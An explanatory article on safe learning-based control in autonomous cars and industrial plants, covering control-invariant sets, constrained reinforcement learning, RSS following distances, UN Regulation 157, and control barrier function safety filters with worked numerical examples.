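# Safe learning-based control in autonomous driving and industrial plants

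## Why some limits must hold at every moment

A controller is the rule that turns a machine's measurements into actions. In learning-based control, that rule comes at least partly from data. The actions are steering, braking and accelerating in a car, and mostly setting valve positions and pump speeds in a chemical plant. Engineers in both fields have long designed controllers by hand, from physics and experience, and still do for most purposes. But neural networks now help control driverless cars and have begun to run parts of some plants.

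In both fields, some limits must hold at every instant while the machine runs, because crossing one even once can kill people or wreck the equipment. A car must not hit a pedestrian, and a reactor must not get so hot that its contents decompose. Most machine learning works by improving an average, which does not guarantee that such a limit always holds.

### State, action and constraint

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, written x: the numbers that one needs to know now in order to predict what each possible action will lead to. For a car approaching an obstacle these are the distance and the speed. For a stirred reactor they are the temperature and the concentrations of the chemicals. The action, u, is whatever the controller can set. Time runs in steps numbered k, perhaps a tenth of a second long in a car. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based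 Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the whole system as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here f describes the physics, and w represents all the influences on the next state that the controller doesn't choose, such as a gust of wind, a patch of ice or an impurity in the feed. The controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a function that gives an action u(k) for each state x(k). A learned controller, usually a neural network, is one that an algorithm has fitted to data or found by trial and error.

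A safety constraint takes the form g(x, u) ≤ 0, where g is negative inside the limit and positive beyond it. For the reactor, g can be the temperature minus the highest permitted temperature. For the car, it can be the smallest permitted gap minus the actual gap. Constraints also apply to actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the lane as an example of a limit on a self-driving car's state, and the finite strength of its actuators (the parts that carry out commands) as a limit on its actions. The gap is hard to keep because the brakes have finite strength.

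### A crash that is certain before it happens

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that blocks the road, with no room to steer around it. Its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 900/12 = 75 m.

A car travelling at 30 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead has hit nothing, so the constraint against collision holds with 60 m to spare. But even if the car brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s² from that moment, it reaches the obstacle at √(900 − 2·6·60) ≈ 13.4 m/s, about 48 km/h. Every reading of the gap is acceptable during the 2.8 seconds before impact, yet no action available in that time can prevent the crash. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026)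 uses the same example with a robot and a wall.

A monitor that checks only the gap therefore raises the alarm too late. A better quantity to monitor is the margin m = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after an emergency stop. When the car brakes at a rate b between zero and a, the distance d shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at rate v·b/a, so the margin changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a). This rate is zero under full braking and negative under gentler braking. This means that full braking avoids the obstacle if the margin is zero or more, but no amount of braking can restore a negative margin. At 60 m the margin is −15 m.

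The states with m ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set: from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. Written out in general, a set S has this property if

for every x in S there is an action u, with g(x, u) ≤ 0, such that f(x, u, w) lies in S for every w in W

where W contains all the disturbances that the designer thinks possible. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call a set safe if it has this property and also lies wholly inside the constraint. The largest such set contains exactly the states from which persistent constraint satisfaction, meaning that the limit holds now and at every later step, is possible at all.

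Control invariance is a property of the machine and its surroundings, so it guarantees only that a safe action exists. A learned controller may still choose an unsafe one, so engineers often add a safety filter that checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary. The set is also only as accurate as the numbers used to compute it. If rain cuts the available braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 75 m to 112.5 m. A controller that assumes dry-road braking would treat an obstacle 80 m away as safe with 5 m to spare, when the car actually needs another 32.5 m to stop.

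The boundary can be found by hand for two state variables, but finding it quickly becomes a serious computation as variables are added. Wang and colleagues use the example of a small vehicle on a race track, which has five variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate) and requires a numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. This method starts from the states that violate the constraint and works backwards to all those from which a violation is unavoidable. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Derajić, computing one solution takes seconds to minutes even for robots with only a few state variables, and a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would need a new solution with every observation. Industrial plants have even more variables, and a single distillation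 column may have hundreds, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. For real systems, engineers therefore mostly work with simplified models or with a smaller set of states that they can prove to be invariant.

### What an expected total permits

Reinforcement learning is the main way of obtaining a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so as to increase

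E[ Σ γᵏ r(x(k), u(k)) ]

The sum is the total reward of one run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1, and E is the average over all the runs that might occur. The expression contains no limits. Subtracting a penalty for each violation discourages violations, but enough extra reward can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 10,000 points, and a more aggressive driving style gains 2 points per trip while causing one extra crash in 10,000 trips. The extra crashes lose only 1 point per trip on average, so training will favour the aggressive style. A larger penalty would reverse this particular trade-off, but others could still favour violations. Bloor and colleagues add that good penalty values are hard to find, and that even these don't guarantee the limits will be strictly satisfied.

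A constrained Markov decision process separates safety from reward. The algorithm still maximises expected reward, but now subject to

E[ Σ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ B

where c is a cost for being in an unsafe state and B is a budget. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a common way to model safe reinforcement learning. In the version that Bloor and colleagues give for a reactor, the controller incurs a cost whenever the temperature passes its maximum, and the average cost over many runs must stay below a threshold. They call the result statistical safety, because individual violations remain allowed.

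A robotaxi service might score each trip 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.0001 for the average score, or one violation in 10,000 trips. At 500,000 trips a week, a controller could meet this budget exactly and still commit 50 violations a week, or about 2,600 a year. More training would not help, because individual runs can break the safety limit even when the learned controller is optimal for the problem as posed, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out.

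Several recent papers therefore constrain each step separately. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does this to prevent low cost at one step from offsetting excess cost at another, although the learner may still violate the limits while it explores. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the overall budget and converts what remains of it into a ceiling on the cost of each action. Both are improvements, but a ceiling on the present step's cost does not by itself keep the braking car safe, because that cost is still zero at 60 m and 30 m/s. The cost has to reflect the safety margin, and defining that margin requires the control-invariant set or something close to it.

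Stating a limit as a probability helps only if the period it covers is chosen carefully. Brunke and colleagues rank a constraint that holds with a given probability at each step above one that is merely encouraged and below one that is guaranteed. If that probability is 99.99% and the controller acts ten times a second, a 20-minute trip has 12,000 steps, and the requirement permits an average of 1.2 violating steps per trip. If violations were independent, about 70% of trips would contain at least one. Real violations cluster, so fewer trips would have them and each violation would last longer, but the driving would still be unsafe.

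Constraints on expected cost can protect better than these examples suggest. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a well-chosen cost, such a constraint also bounds the probability of violation. For a run of T+1 steps, let each unsafe step cost 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe step cost −δ/(T+1), and require the expected total to be at most zero. The total for a run is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability that a run contains any unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. Discounting adds a small error term. The probability bound does not imply the cost constraint, because a controller whose violations are rare but long may satisfy the first and break the second.

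This seems right, but the difficulty is now in choosing δ. With δ at one in 10,000, the imaginary robotaxi service could again have as many as 50 bad trips a week. Limiting these to one a year would require a δ of about one in 26 million, and an algorithm that estimates the rate by sampling would have to run tens of millions of trips to see a violation or two. The bound also holds only for the conditions included in the average.

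Engineers also cannot require a hard guarantee against every disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues observe that strictly satisfying constraints under uncertainty may be infeasible or far too conservative, and that many designers therefore allow brief violations at a penalty. If the disturbance set W in the definition of a control-invariant set includes a child stepping out from behind any parked van at any moment, the only safe speed past a row of vans is close to zero, so any guarantee that lets a car move at a useful speed must leave some disturbances out.

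### Why roads and plants demand more than a good average

Some limits must hold at every moment partly because a system can store more energy than its controls can remove in time. A two-tonne car at 30 m/s has 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy. In the example, the brakes remove four fifths of that over the 60 m, and the remaining 180 kilojoules go into the collision. A reactor stores energy in chemicals that have yet to react. Many reactions speed up as they warm, so a reactor, like the car at 60 m, can still be within its temperature limit when even full cooling can no longer keep it there.

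The harm is also irreversible, yet an expected cost is a sum in which later months without a crash can offset a fatal one. Much of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Unlike a passenger, who chose to get in, pedestrians on a crossing and families living beside a plant had no say in how the designers traded speed or yield against danger, and they gain little from that choice.

In continuous operation, even rare limit violations recur. A plant that runs 8,000 hours a year and crosses a limit once every 10,000 operating hours will cross it about every fifteen months.

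Finally, reinforcement learning normally learns by failing, and vehicles and plants leave little room for failure. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this way of learning with a standard exercise in which a controller learns to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. The algorithm sometimes picks random actions to discover better ones, its performance can worsen for a while during training, and whenever the cart leaves its track, the run ends and another begins. A reactor cannot simply be restarted like this after a failure. Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during training from safety in use, and statistical safety from hard safety, which holds at every time step. They write that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while the standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety once training is over.

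Engineers can avoid experiments on the real machine by training the controller in simulation or on records of past operation. But a simulator is a model of f and w, and it has errors too. Training on records is subject to distribution shift, which means that the new controller reaches situations the old data hardly cover. This is a particular problem for safety because a well-run plant spends very little time near its limits, so its records contain the least information about the states where a mistake matters most.

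Autonomous driving and industrial plant control differ mainly in how well anyone knows the system's state. A plant is a bounded system with fixed vessels, and its operators decide what goes into them. Thermometers and pressure gauges measure much of what matters, although operators may have to estimate some concentrations. On an open road, the state includes where other people are and what they are about to do, and the car must infer both from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Derajić notes that any robot in this position has a limited field of view and discovers obstacles only as it moves, while other agents appear and change course.

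A car that brakes at 6 m/s² and can detect an obstacle only from 60 m away must stay below √(2·6·60) ≈ 26.8 m/s, about 97 km/h, to stop in time. The safety argument therefore depends on the car detecting every obstacle within 60 m, which the braking formula cannot establish. A plant's safety argument similarly depends on a thermometer working, but engineers have failure rates for thermometers and can install three and compare the readings. Installing three cameras may give less protection, because all three can miss the same dark-clothed pedestrian for the same reason.

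### Hazards, functional safety and operating conditions

Safety engineers had a method for dangerous machines long before anyone trained a controller. They begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the hazards and work out how each could lead to an injury. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as pressurised gas in a vessel or a car moving towards a person.

Functional safety is the discipline of making protective functions reliable enough for the risk they control. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508. In an overview of the standard, its publisher, IEC (2022), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A relief valve triggered by a sensor is therefore functional safety, while a vessel wall thick enough for any possible pressure is not, although it also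 makes a plant safer. In the overview's example, a valve should open within 2 seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, to keep a vessel from rupturing. Engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what such a function has to do, and a separate risk assessment to determine how reliably it must do it, which they express as one of four safety integrity levels.

Functional safety also involves some risk, but from a different source than in reinforcement learning with an expected-cost constraint. In functional safety, the rule for the valve is exact and applies at every moment, and the risk is that the sensor, the logic or the valve will fail to carry it out. Under an expected-cost constraint, the controller can violate a limit even when it is working as designed.

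This makes it very important to get the written rule right. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of the failures primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning, so roughly two thirds were in the system before it entered service. The sample is small, but it suggests that worn-out parts account for a minor share of failures and that wrong or missing specifications account for a larger one. Most of what a learned controller does has no written specification. The training data and the reward take its place, and the controller can create a hazard even when every component is working.

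For automated vehicles, engineers also write down the conditions a system is meant for, called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE and mentions weather, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. An international standard, ISO 34503, organises such conditions into a hierarchy. According to the summary in iTeh's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, since a car that could drive itself everywhere would have an unlimited domain.

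The operational design domain describes in words much of what W defines mathematically in the notation above. The brakes are assumed to deliver 6 m/s² on a dry road, so the figure of 75 m does not hold on a wet one. A plant's walls and feedstock specification do much to keep conditions within its domain. A car has only a description of its domain, and rain can start halfway through a trip. The car then has to detect that it is leaving its domain with the same sensors that the rain is degrading.

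## A safe following distance and the filter that enforces it

On a road, the obstacle ahead is usually another moving car. Keeping one's full stopping distance behind it is more cautious than necessary, because that car also needs some distance to stop. That distance depends on how hard its driver brakes, which the car behind cannot measure in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed dealing with this uncertainty through fixed assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

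In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask that a car never cause an accident and that it leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not ask it to avoid every collision, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from driving into it. They take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Their rules also cover cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive action, but the following distance comes from the simplest rule, which is not to hit anyone from behind.

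### The minimum distance, term by term

Two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate B, the hardest braking that the rule assumes of it. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and until then it may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than

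d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or larger than zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it begins to brake, 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m. It is then travelling at 31 m/s, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed, 961/8 ≈ 120.1 m. The last term, which is subtracted, is the distance the front car covers while stopping, 900/16 ≈ 56.3 m. The safe following distance is therefore 79.1 m, or about 2.6 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

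Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. The front car loses speed faster, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the smallest gap could occur while both were still moving, and the formula would not account for it.

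The distance is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 71 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 103 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| No limit on the lead car's braking | 135 m |

Removing the limit on the lead car's braking has the largest effect, adding 56 m to the safe following distance. The following car's braking, which a manufacturer can measure, has the next largest effect. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the distance by 40 m. The 4 m/s² figure is the braking the car must be able to deliver every time, including with worn tyres and a full load, rather than the most its brakes can do.

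A car may end up closer than d, for instance because the car in front has begun to brake, so RSS also prescribes a "proper response". The car may use its response time, but must then brake at b or more until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must stay there while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The proof starts from a moment when the gap is sufficient. If the gap later becomes too small, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is sufficient again, even if the car has to stop and wait, because d was constructed to guarantee this. The same argument then applies from that new moment.

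Each nearby car imposes an upper limit on the controlled car's acceleration, and the controlled car must stay within the lowest. The computation therefore grows linearly with the number of nearby cars, and the limits never conflict. They could conflict if RSS also required cars to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, because a car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

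*Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* verified this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper proves that cars obeying the rule do not collide and that the rule is optimal in the direction of travel. The machine check makes an algebra error very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether real drivers ever brake harder than 8 m/s².

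### What the UN and IEEE ask for

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission that administers international vehicle rules, contains a following-distance rule that is already law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate by themselves within a lane. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

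The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. It set a minimum time gap that rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, and the minimum distance is this time multiplied by the car's speed. With the lead car at the same speed and the assumptions of the example above, RSS gives similar distances:

| Speed | UN minimum | RSS minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 6.5 m |
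| 30 km/h | 10.8 m | 11.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 16.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 22.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 30.2 m |

The agreement depends on the two cars having equal speeds, because the UN distance ignores the lead car's speed. A car doing 60 km/h behind one doing 30 km/h would need 43 m under RSS, but the UN minimum is still 26.7 m. The regulation also required a forward detection range of at least 46 m. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 60 km/h would need 47.6 m under the RSS assumptions, or 43 m if it doesn't accelerate during its response.

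For vehicles that cut in, the regulation has a separate test based on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid a crash if the other vehicle keeps its lower speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and if the time to collision is long enough. The clock stops when the intruding front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and at that point the time to collision must exceed

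v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. Multiplying by v_rel turns this into a distance, 0.35·v_rel + v_rel²/12, which is just enough for a delay of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s² down to the other vehicle's speed.

If a vehicle doing 40 km/h moves in front of one doing 60 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 s, or a gap of 4.5 m. The RSS distance for the same speeds is about 40 m. It is longer because RSS assumes that the other vehicle may brake hard at any moment, while the cut-in test assumes that the vehicle holds its speed. A car that just passes the UN test would therefore crash if the vehicle cutting in also braked sharply. RSS deals with this partly by assigning responsibility through its rule against reckless cutting in. For conditions that the regulation does not spell out, its standard is how well a competent and careful human driver could minimise the risk.

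The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avert, and it prohibits the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

The engineering society IEEE has tried to define what is reasonably foreseeable. Its standard 2846 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in a set of common driving scenarios. These assumptions cover how others move, including how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, and are meant to keep the car safe without constraining it unnecessarily (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). Choosing the values is a separate task, so two companies can both use the standard and still arrive at different following distances. A companion document (IEEE, 2024) covers how to choose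 the values, update them as a scene unfolds and validate them, but IEEE says that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Correcting a learned planner

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. A planner trained by reinforcement learning without a model of the car has no built-in guarantee of safety, according to a comparison of methods by Schoellig and colleagues. RSS does not depend on how a planner works, so engineers can leave the learned planner unchanged and place a safety filter between it and the brakes. Waymo's onboard validation layer and NVIDIA's parallel safety stack are commercial examples of a separate check on learned driving software.

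Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The proper response in RSS resembles a switching filter because the planner controls the car until the gap becomes too small, and then hard braking takes over. Switching interferes as little as possible, but if the planner keeps driving towards the limit, control can alternate between the planner and hard braking, making the ride jerky.

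A control barrier function gives a smoother correction. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use a condition that in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. When the margin h is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), which stays positive forever.

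At each moment the filter then solves a small optimisation problem. Given the planner's proposal u_plan, it

minimises (u − u_plan)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

and so finds the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Take a car at 25 m/s that is 50 m behind another doing 20 m/s. The designer requires a headway of 1.8 s, so h = gap − 1.8 s × speed = 50 − 45 = 5 m, and sets α to 0.5 per second. The gap is shrinking at 5 m/s, and an acceleration u changes the required headway distance at a rate of 1.8u. The margin therefore changes at the rate −5 − 1.8u, and the condition becomes

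−5 − 1.8u ≥ −0.5 · 5, so u ≤ −1.39 m/s²

The car must brake at 1.39 m/s² or more. If the planner proposes to accelerate, hold the car's speed or brake at 1 m/s², the filter substitutes braking at 1.39 m/s². If the planner proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes that on. The calculation does not depend on how the planner arrived at its proposal.

The constant α determines when the filter steps in. With α at 0.1 per second, the filter would require 2.5 m/s² of braking in the same situation. With α at 2 per second, the car could still accelerate at up to 2.8 m/s², but it would have to brake harder later.

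### Filters that look further ahead

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of future actions that begins as close as possible to the planner's proposal, respects every limit along the way and ends in a control-invariant set, such as the states in which the car is standing still with nothing about to hit it. It carries out the first action and then searches again. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) also describes a variant called predictive shielding, which skips the search. It simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, from the state the proposed action would lead to, and accepts the proposal only if the backup policy still reaches safety. The amount of computation depends on how far ahead the filter must look. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 7.5 s to stop, which is 75 steps of 0.1 s, and the filter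 must search or simulate all of them ten times a second. Lunardi and colleagues note that even simulation can be too slow for real-time use, and that a planner that doesn't account for the limits may trigger the backup so often that performance suffers.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does most of its computation at the design stage. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin to the limit that the system will have from then on under the best possible control. In the version that Lunardi and colleagues describe, a second player always chooses the worst disturbance. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set. The filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged while V is positive and switches at the boundary to the action that raises V fastest. Looking up V in a table on the road is quick, but filling the table beforehand takes a lot of computation. With 100 grid values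 per variable, a gap and two speeds need a million entries, the five variables of the race-track vehicle need ten billion, and ten variables need 10²⁰. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend this method for systems with few variables and known equations, and learned approximations for larger ones. Car-following is simple enough not to need a grid. If the response time is zero and b is the hardest braking available, the RSS distance is exactly the boundary where V = 0.

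### A filtered truck that still came too close

Alan and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a full-size truck, an International ProStar+ tractor without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and received that vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by radio, while a person steered. The filter was applied to a hand-designed cruise controller, so the experiment did not test a learned one.

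The required gap, in metres, was a formula in the two speeds:

2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_L + 0.03(v² − v·v_L − v_L²)

When both vehicles travel at 16 m/s, this distance is 21.5 m. The design assumed that the lead vehicle would never brake harder than 10 m/s² or exceed 20 m/s. To make the runs comparable, the researchers fed the truck a recording of one hard braking event as if it were live, and measured safety by the margin h relative to the recorded motion. A real vehicle ahead repeated that motion to make the result visible.

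In simulation, the cruise controller kept to the distance limit only when the filter was added. On the real truck, it broke the limit in every run, with or without the filter. The truck's brakes and engine responded to each command with a delay that the model did not include, and at worst the actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by about 4 m/s².

The researchers then assumed an error of up to 4.5 m/s² and added extra braking that grows as the margin shrinks. Two parameters shape this addition: ε₀ sets its overall strength, with smaller values giving more braking, and λ sets how quickly it fades as the margin grows. With ε₀ at 0.5 and λ at 0.4, it amounts to about 3.2 m/s² when the margin is zero and both vehicles are doing 16 m/s, but only 0.3 m/s² at the 5.9 m of margin with which the simulations began. They tried nine settings, with three runs each. Four of the settings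 show the range:

| ε₀, λ | Proved lower limit on margin | Smallest measured margin | Added following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8, 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.78 m | 4.3 m |
| 4, 0 | −202.5 m | 1.02 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8, 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |

Five of the nine settings kept the margin positive, and the other four fell at most 1.3 m below zero. This is an improvement, and the best settings added less than 5 m to the normal gap of 25 m. But the proved limits are much lower than the measured margins. The second and third settings in the table behaved almost identically on the road, although their proved limits were −7 m and −202.5 m. Even a limit of −4.4 m does not exclude a crash. The required gap at standstill is 2 m, so a margin of −4.4 m would put the front of the truck 2.4 m inside the vehicle ahead. The only evidence that the truck stops in time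 therefore comes from the measurements, which cover a single braking event.

### What the guarantee assumes

The filter's guarantee holds for any planner, however bad, as long as a few other conditions are met. Each of these conditions can fail on a real road.

One assumption is that the model of the car is right. In the worked example with a 1.8 s headway, if the brakes do nothing for the first half second, the margin falls from 5 m to 2.5 m, below the 3.9 m the condition allows, and the required braking rises from 1.39 to 2.08 m/s². A small delay like this does little harm at an early stage, but the truck example shows what a larger error does during a hard stop.

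Engineers can allow for such errors if they know how large the errors can get. If the car might brake up to 0.5 m/s² less than commanded, the filter in the worked example can stay safe by commanding 1.89 m/s². The proof in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) requires every disturbance to lie in a known, bounded set. For the truck, Alan and colleagues had to estimate the bound from test runs because the interactions inside the drive system were too complicated to calculate. This bound is well supported for similar runs, but the error could exceed it with a heavier load or on an icy road.

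Liu and colleagues also assume that the controller measures the state without error, which is a strong assumption for a car. If the true gap in the worked example is 45 m instead of 50 m, the margin is zero and the car needs 2.8 m/s² of braking, twice what the filter requires. If the sensors miss the lead car, the filter has no constraint to enforce and will pass any proposal. This seems to be the most serious weakness for learned driving, because although the filter removes the need to prove anything about the learned planner, it relies on measurements from another learned component, the one that recognises objects. The truck tests avoided this problem by sending the lead vehicle's motion as data.

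Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing as the answer. If two sensing systems independently make a dangerous mistake about once in 30,000 hours each, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They argue that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving, a feasible amount, would be enough to validate such a system. But this calculation is valid only if the mistakes are independent, and they may not be, as with several cameras.

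The brakes must also be able to deliver the braking the filter requires. The theorem Alan and colleagues use puts no limit on the action, which here means assuming unlimited braking. Suppose the car with the 1.8 s headway is doing 25 m/s and first detects a stationary obstacle at 60 m. The margin is 15 m, and the condition requires braking at 9.7 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², the optimisation has no solution, even though the car could still stop in time by braking steadily at 5.2 m/s². The problem comes from using a fixed headway in seconds for h. If h is instead the distance left over after an emergency stop, gap − v²/(2·6), the margin is 7.9 m and the required braking is about 5.1 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. Wang and colleagues observe that limits on the action make barrier functions harder to design in general. For a system more complicated than a braking car, it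 may be very hard to find a formula for h that respects those limits.

Finally, other drivers must stay within the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Suppose a car obeys the rule by following at the RSS distance of 79 m at 30 m/s, and the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. If the following car brakes at 4 m/s² after the response time, it hits the wreck at about 76 km/h. Even if it brakes at 6 m/s², it hits at about 50 km/h.

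### Are the assumptions too cautious?

Critics of worst-case design say it makes cars too timid. At 30 m/s with a gap of 79 m, and cars 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour. With a gap of 39 m, it carries nearly 2,500. A long gap also invites other drivers to move into it, so the automated car has to drop back again. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which proposed RSS, also warns that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and that assuming no limit on the front car's braking makes normal traffic flow impossible.

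They reply that the assumptions should be reasonable rather than extreme, and that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human and automated drivers. When another vehicle shortens the gap, the UN's lane-keeping regulation allows the system to restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary.

This reply is convincing when the caution comes from uncertainty about the car itself. A manufacturer that can demonstrate reliable braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² halves the following distance at 30 m/s without taking more risk. The truck tests support this, since better-designed extra braking kept the truck within its limit while adding less than 5 m of distance, whereas a cruder setting added 25 m.

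The case for less cautious assumptions is weaker when they concern other drivers. Assuming that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² instead of 10 m/s² shortens the required following distance by 11 m, but it leaves the following car unprotected if the lead car brakes at 9 m/s². Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people brake so hard and how bad the resulting crashes are, which are matters for data and public policy rather than the formula.

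### Learned safe sets and error bounds from live data

Some of the excess caution comes from not knowing the system well, which machine learning can help with. Liu and colleagues' filter estimates unknown parameters while the system runs. It starts with worst-case values and becomes less cautious as measurements rule them out. They demonstrate it in simulation. Two papers from late 2026 put neural networks inside the safety mechanism itself.

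Lunardi and colleagues study safe sets learned by a neural network, which are attractive for machines with too many variables for a grid. The usual guarantee holds only if the learned set is exactly control-invariant, which numerical methods generally cannot ensure. A set can fail this condition even if every state in it is safe. For example, a set might contain every state from which a car can stop in time, except those with speeds below 5 m/s. Each state in the set is safe, but a car that has to stop must pass through the lower speeds and so leave the set. Checking a learned set afterwards also takes a lot of computation, which for one leading method grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

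Their solution is to relax the requirements on the set. They define several broader classes of set, which the system may leave for a limited number of steps as long as it can return, and prove that suitable predictive controllers remain safe with them. If the controller can't find a new plan, it can fall back on a safe-abort manoeuvre that brings the machine to rest, provided that the learned set lies inside a suitable control-invariant one. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, these controllers violated limits less often than existing methods with a similar amount of computation, and one of them also ran on a real arm. They expect the broader sets to be easier to learn and certify, but have not thoroughly tested this. The proofs still require the learned set to have one of the weaker properties, so certifying a neural network is still difficult, though less so than before.

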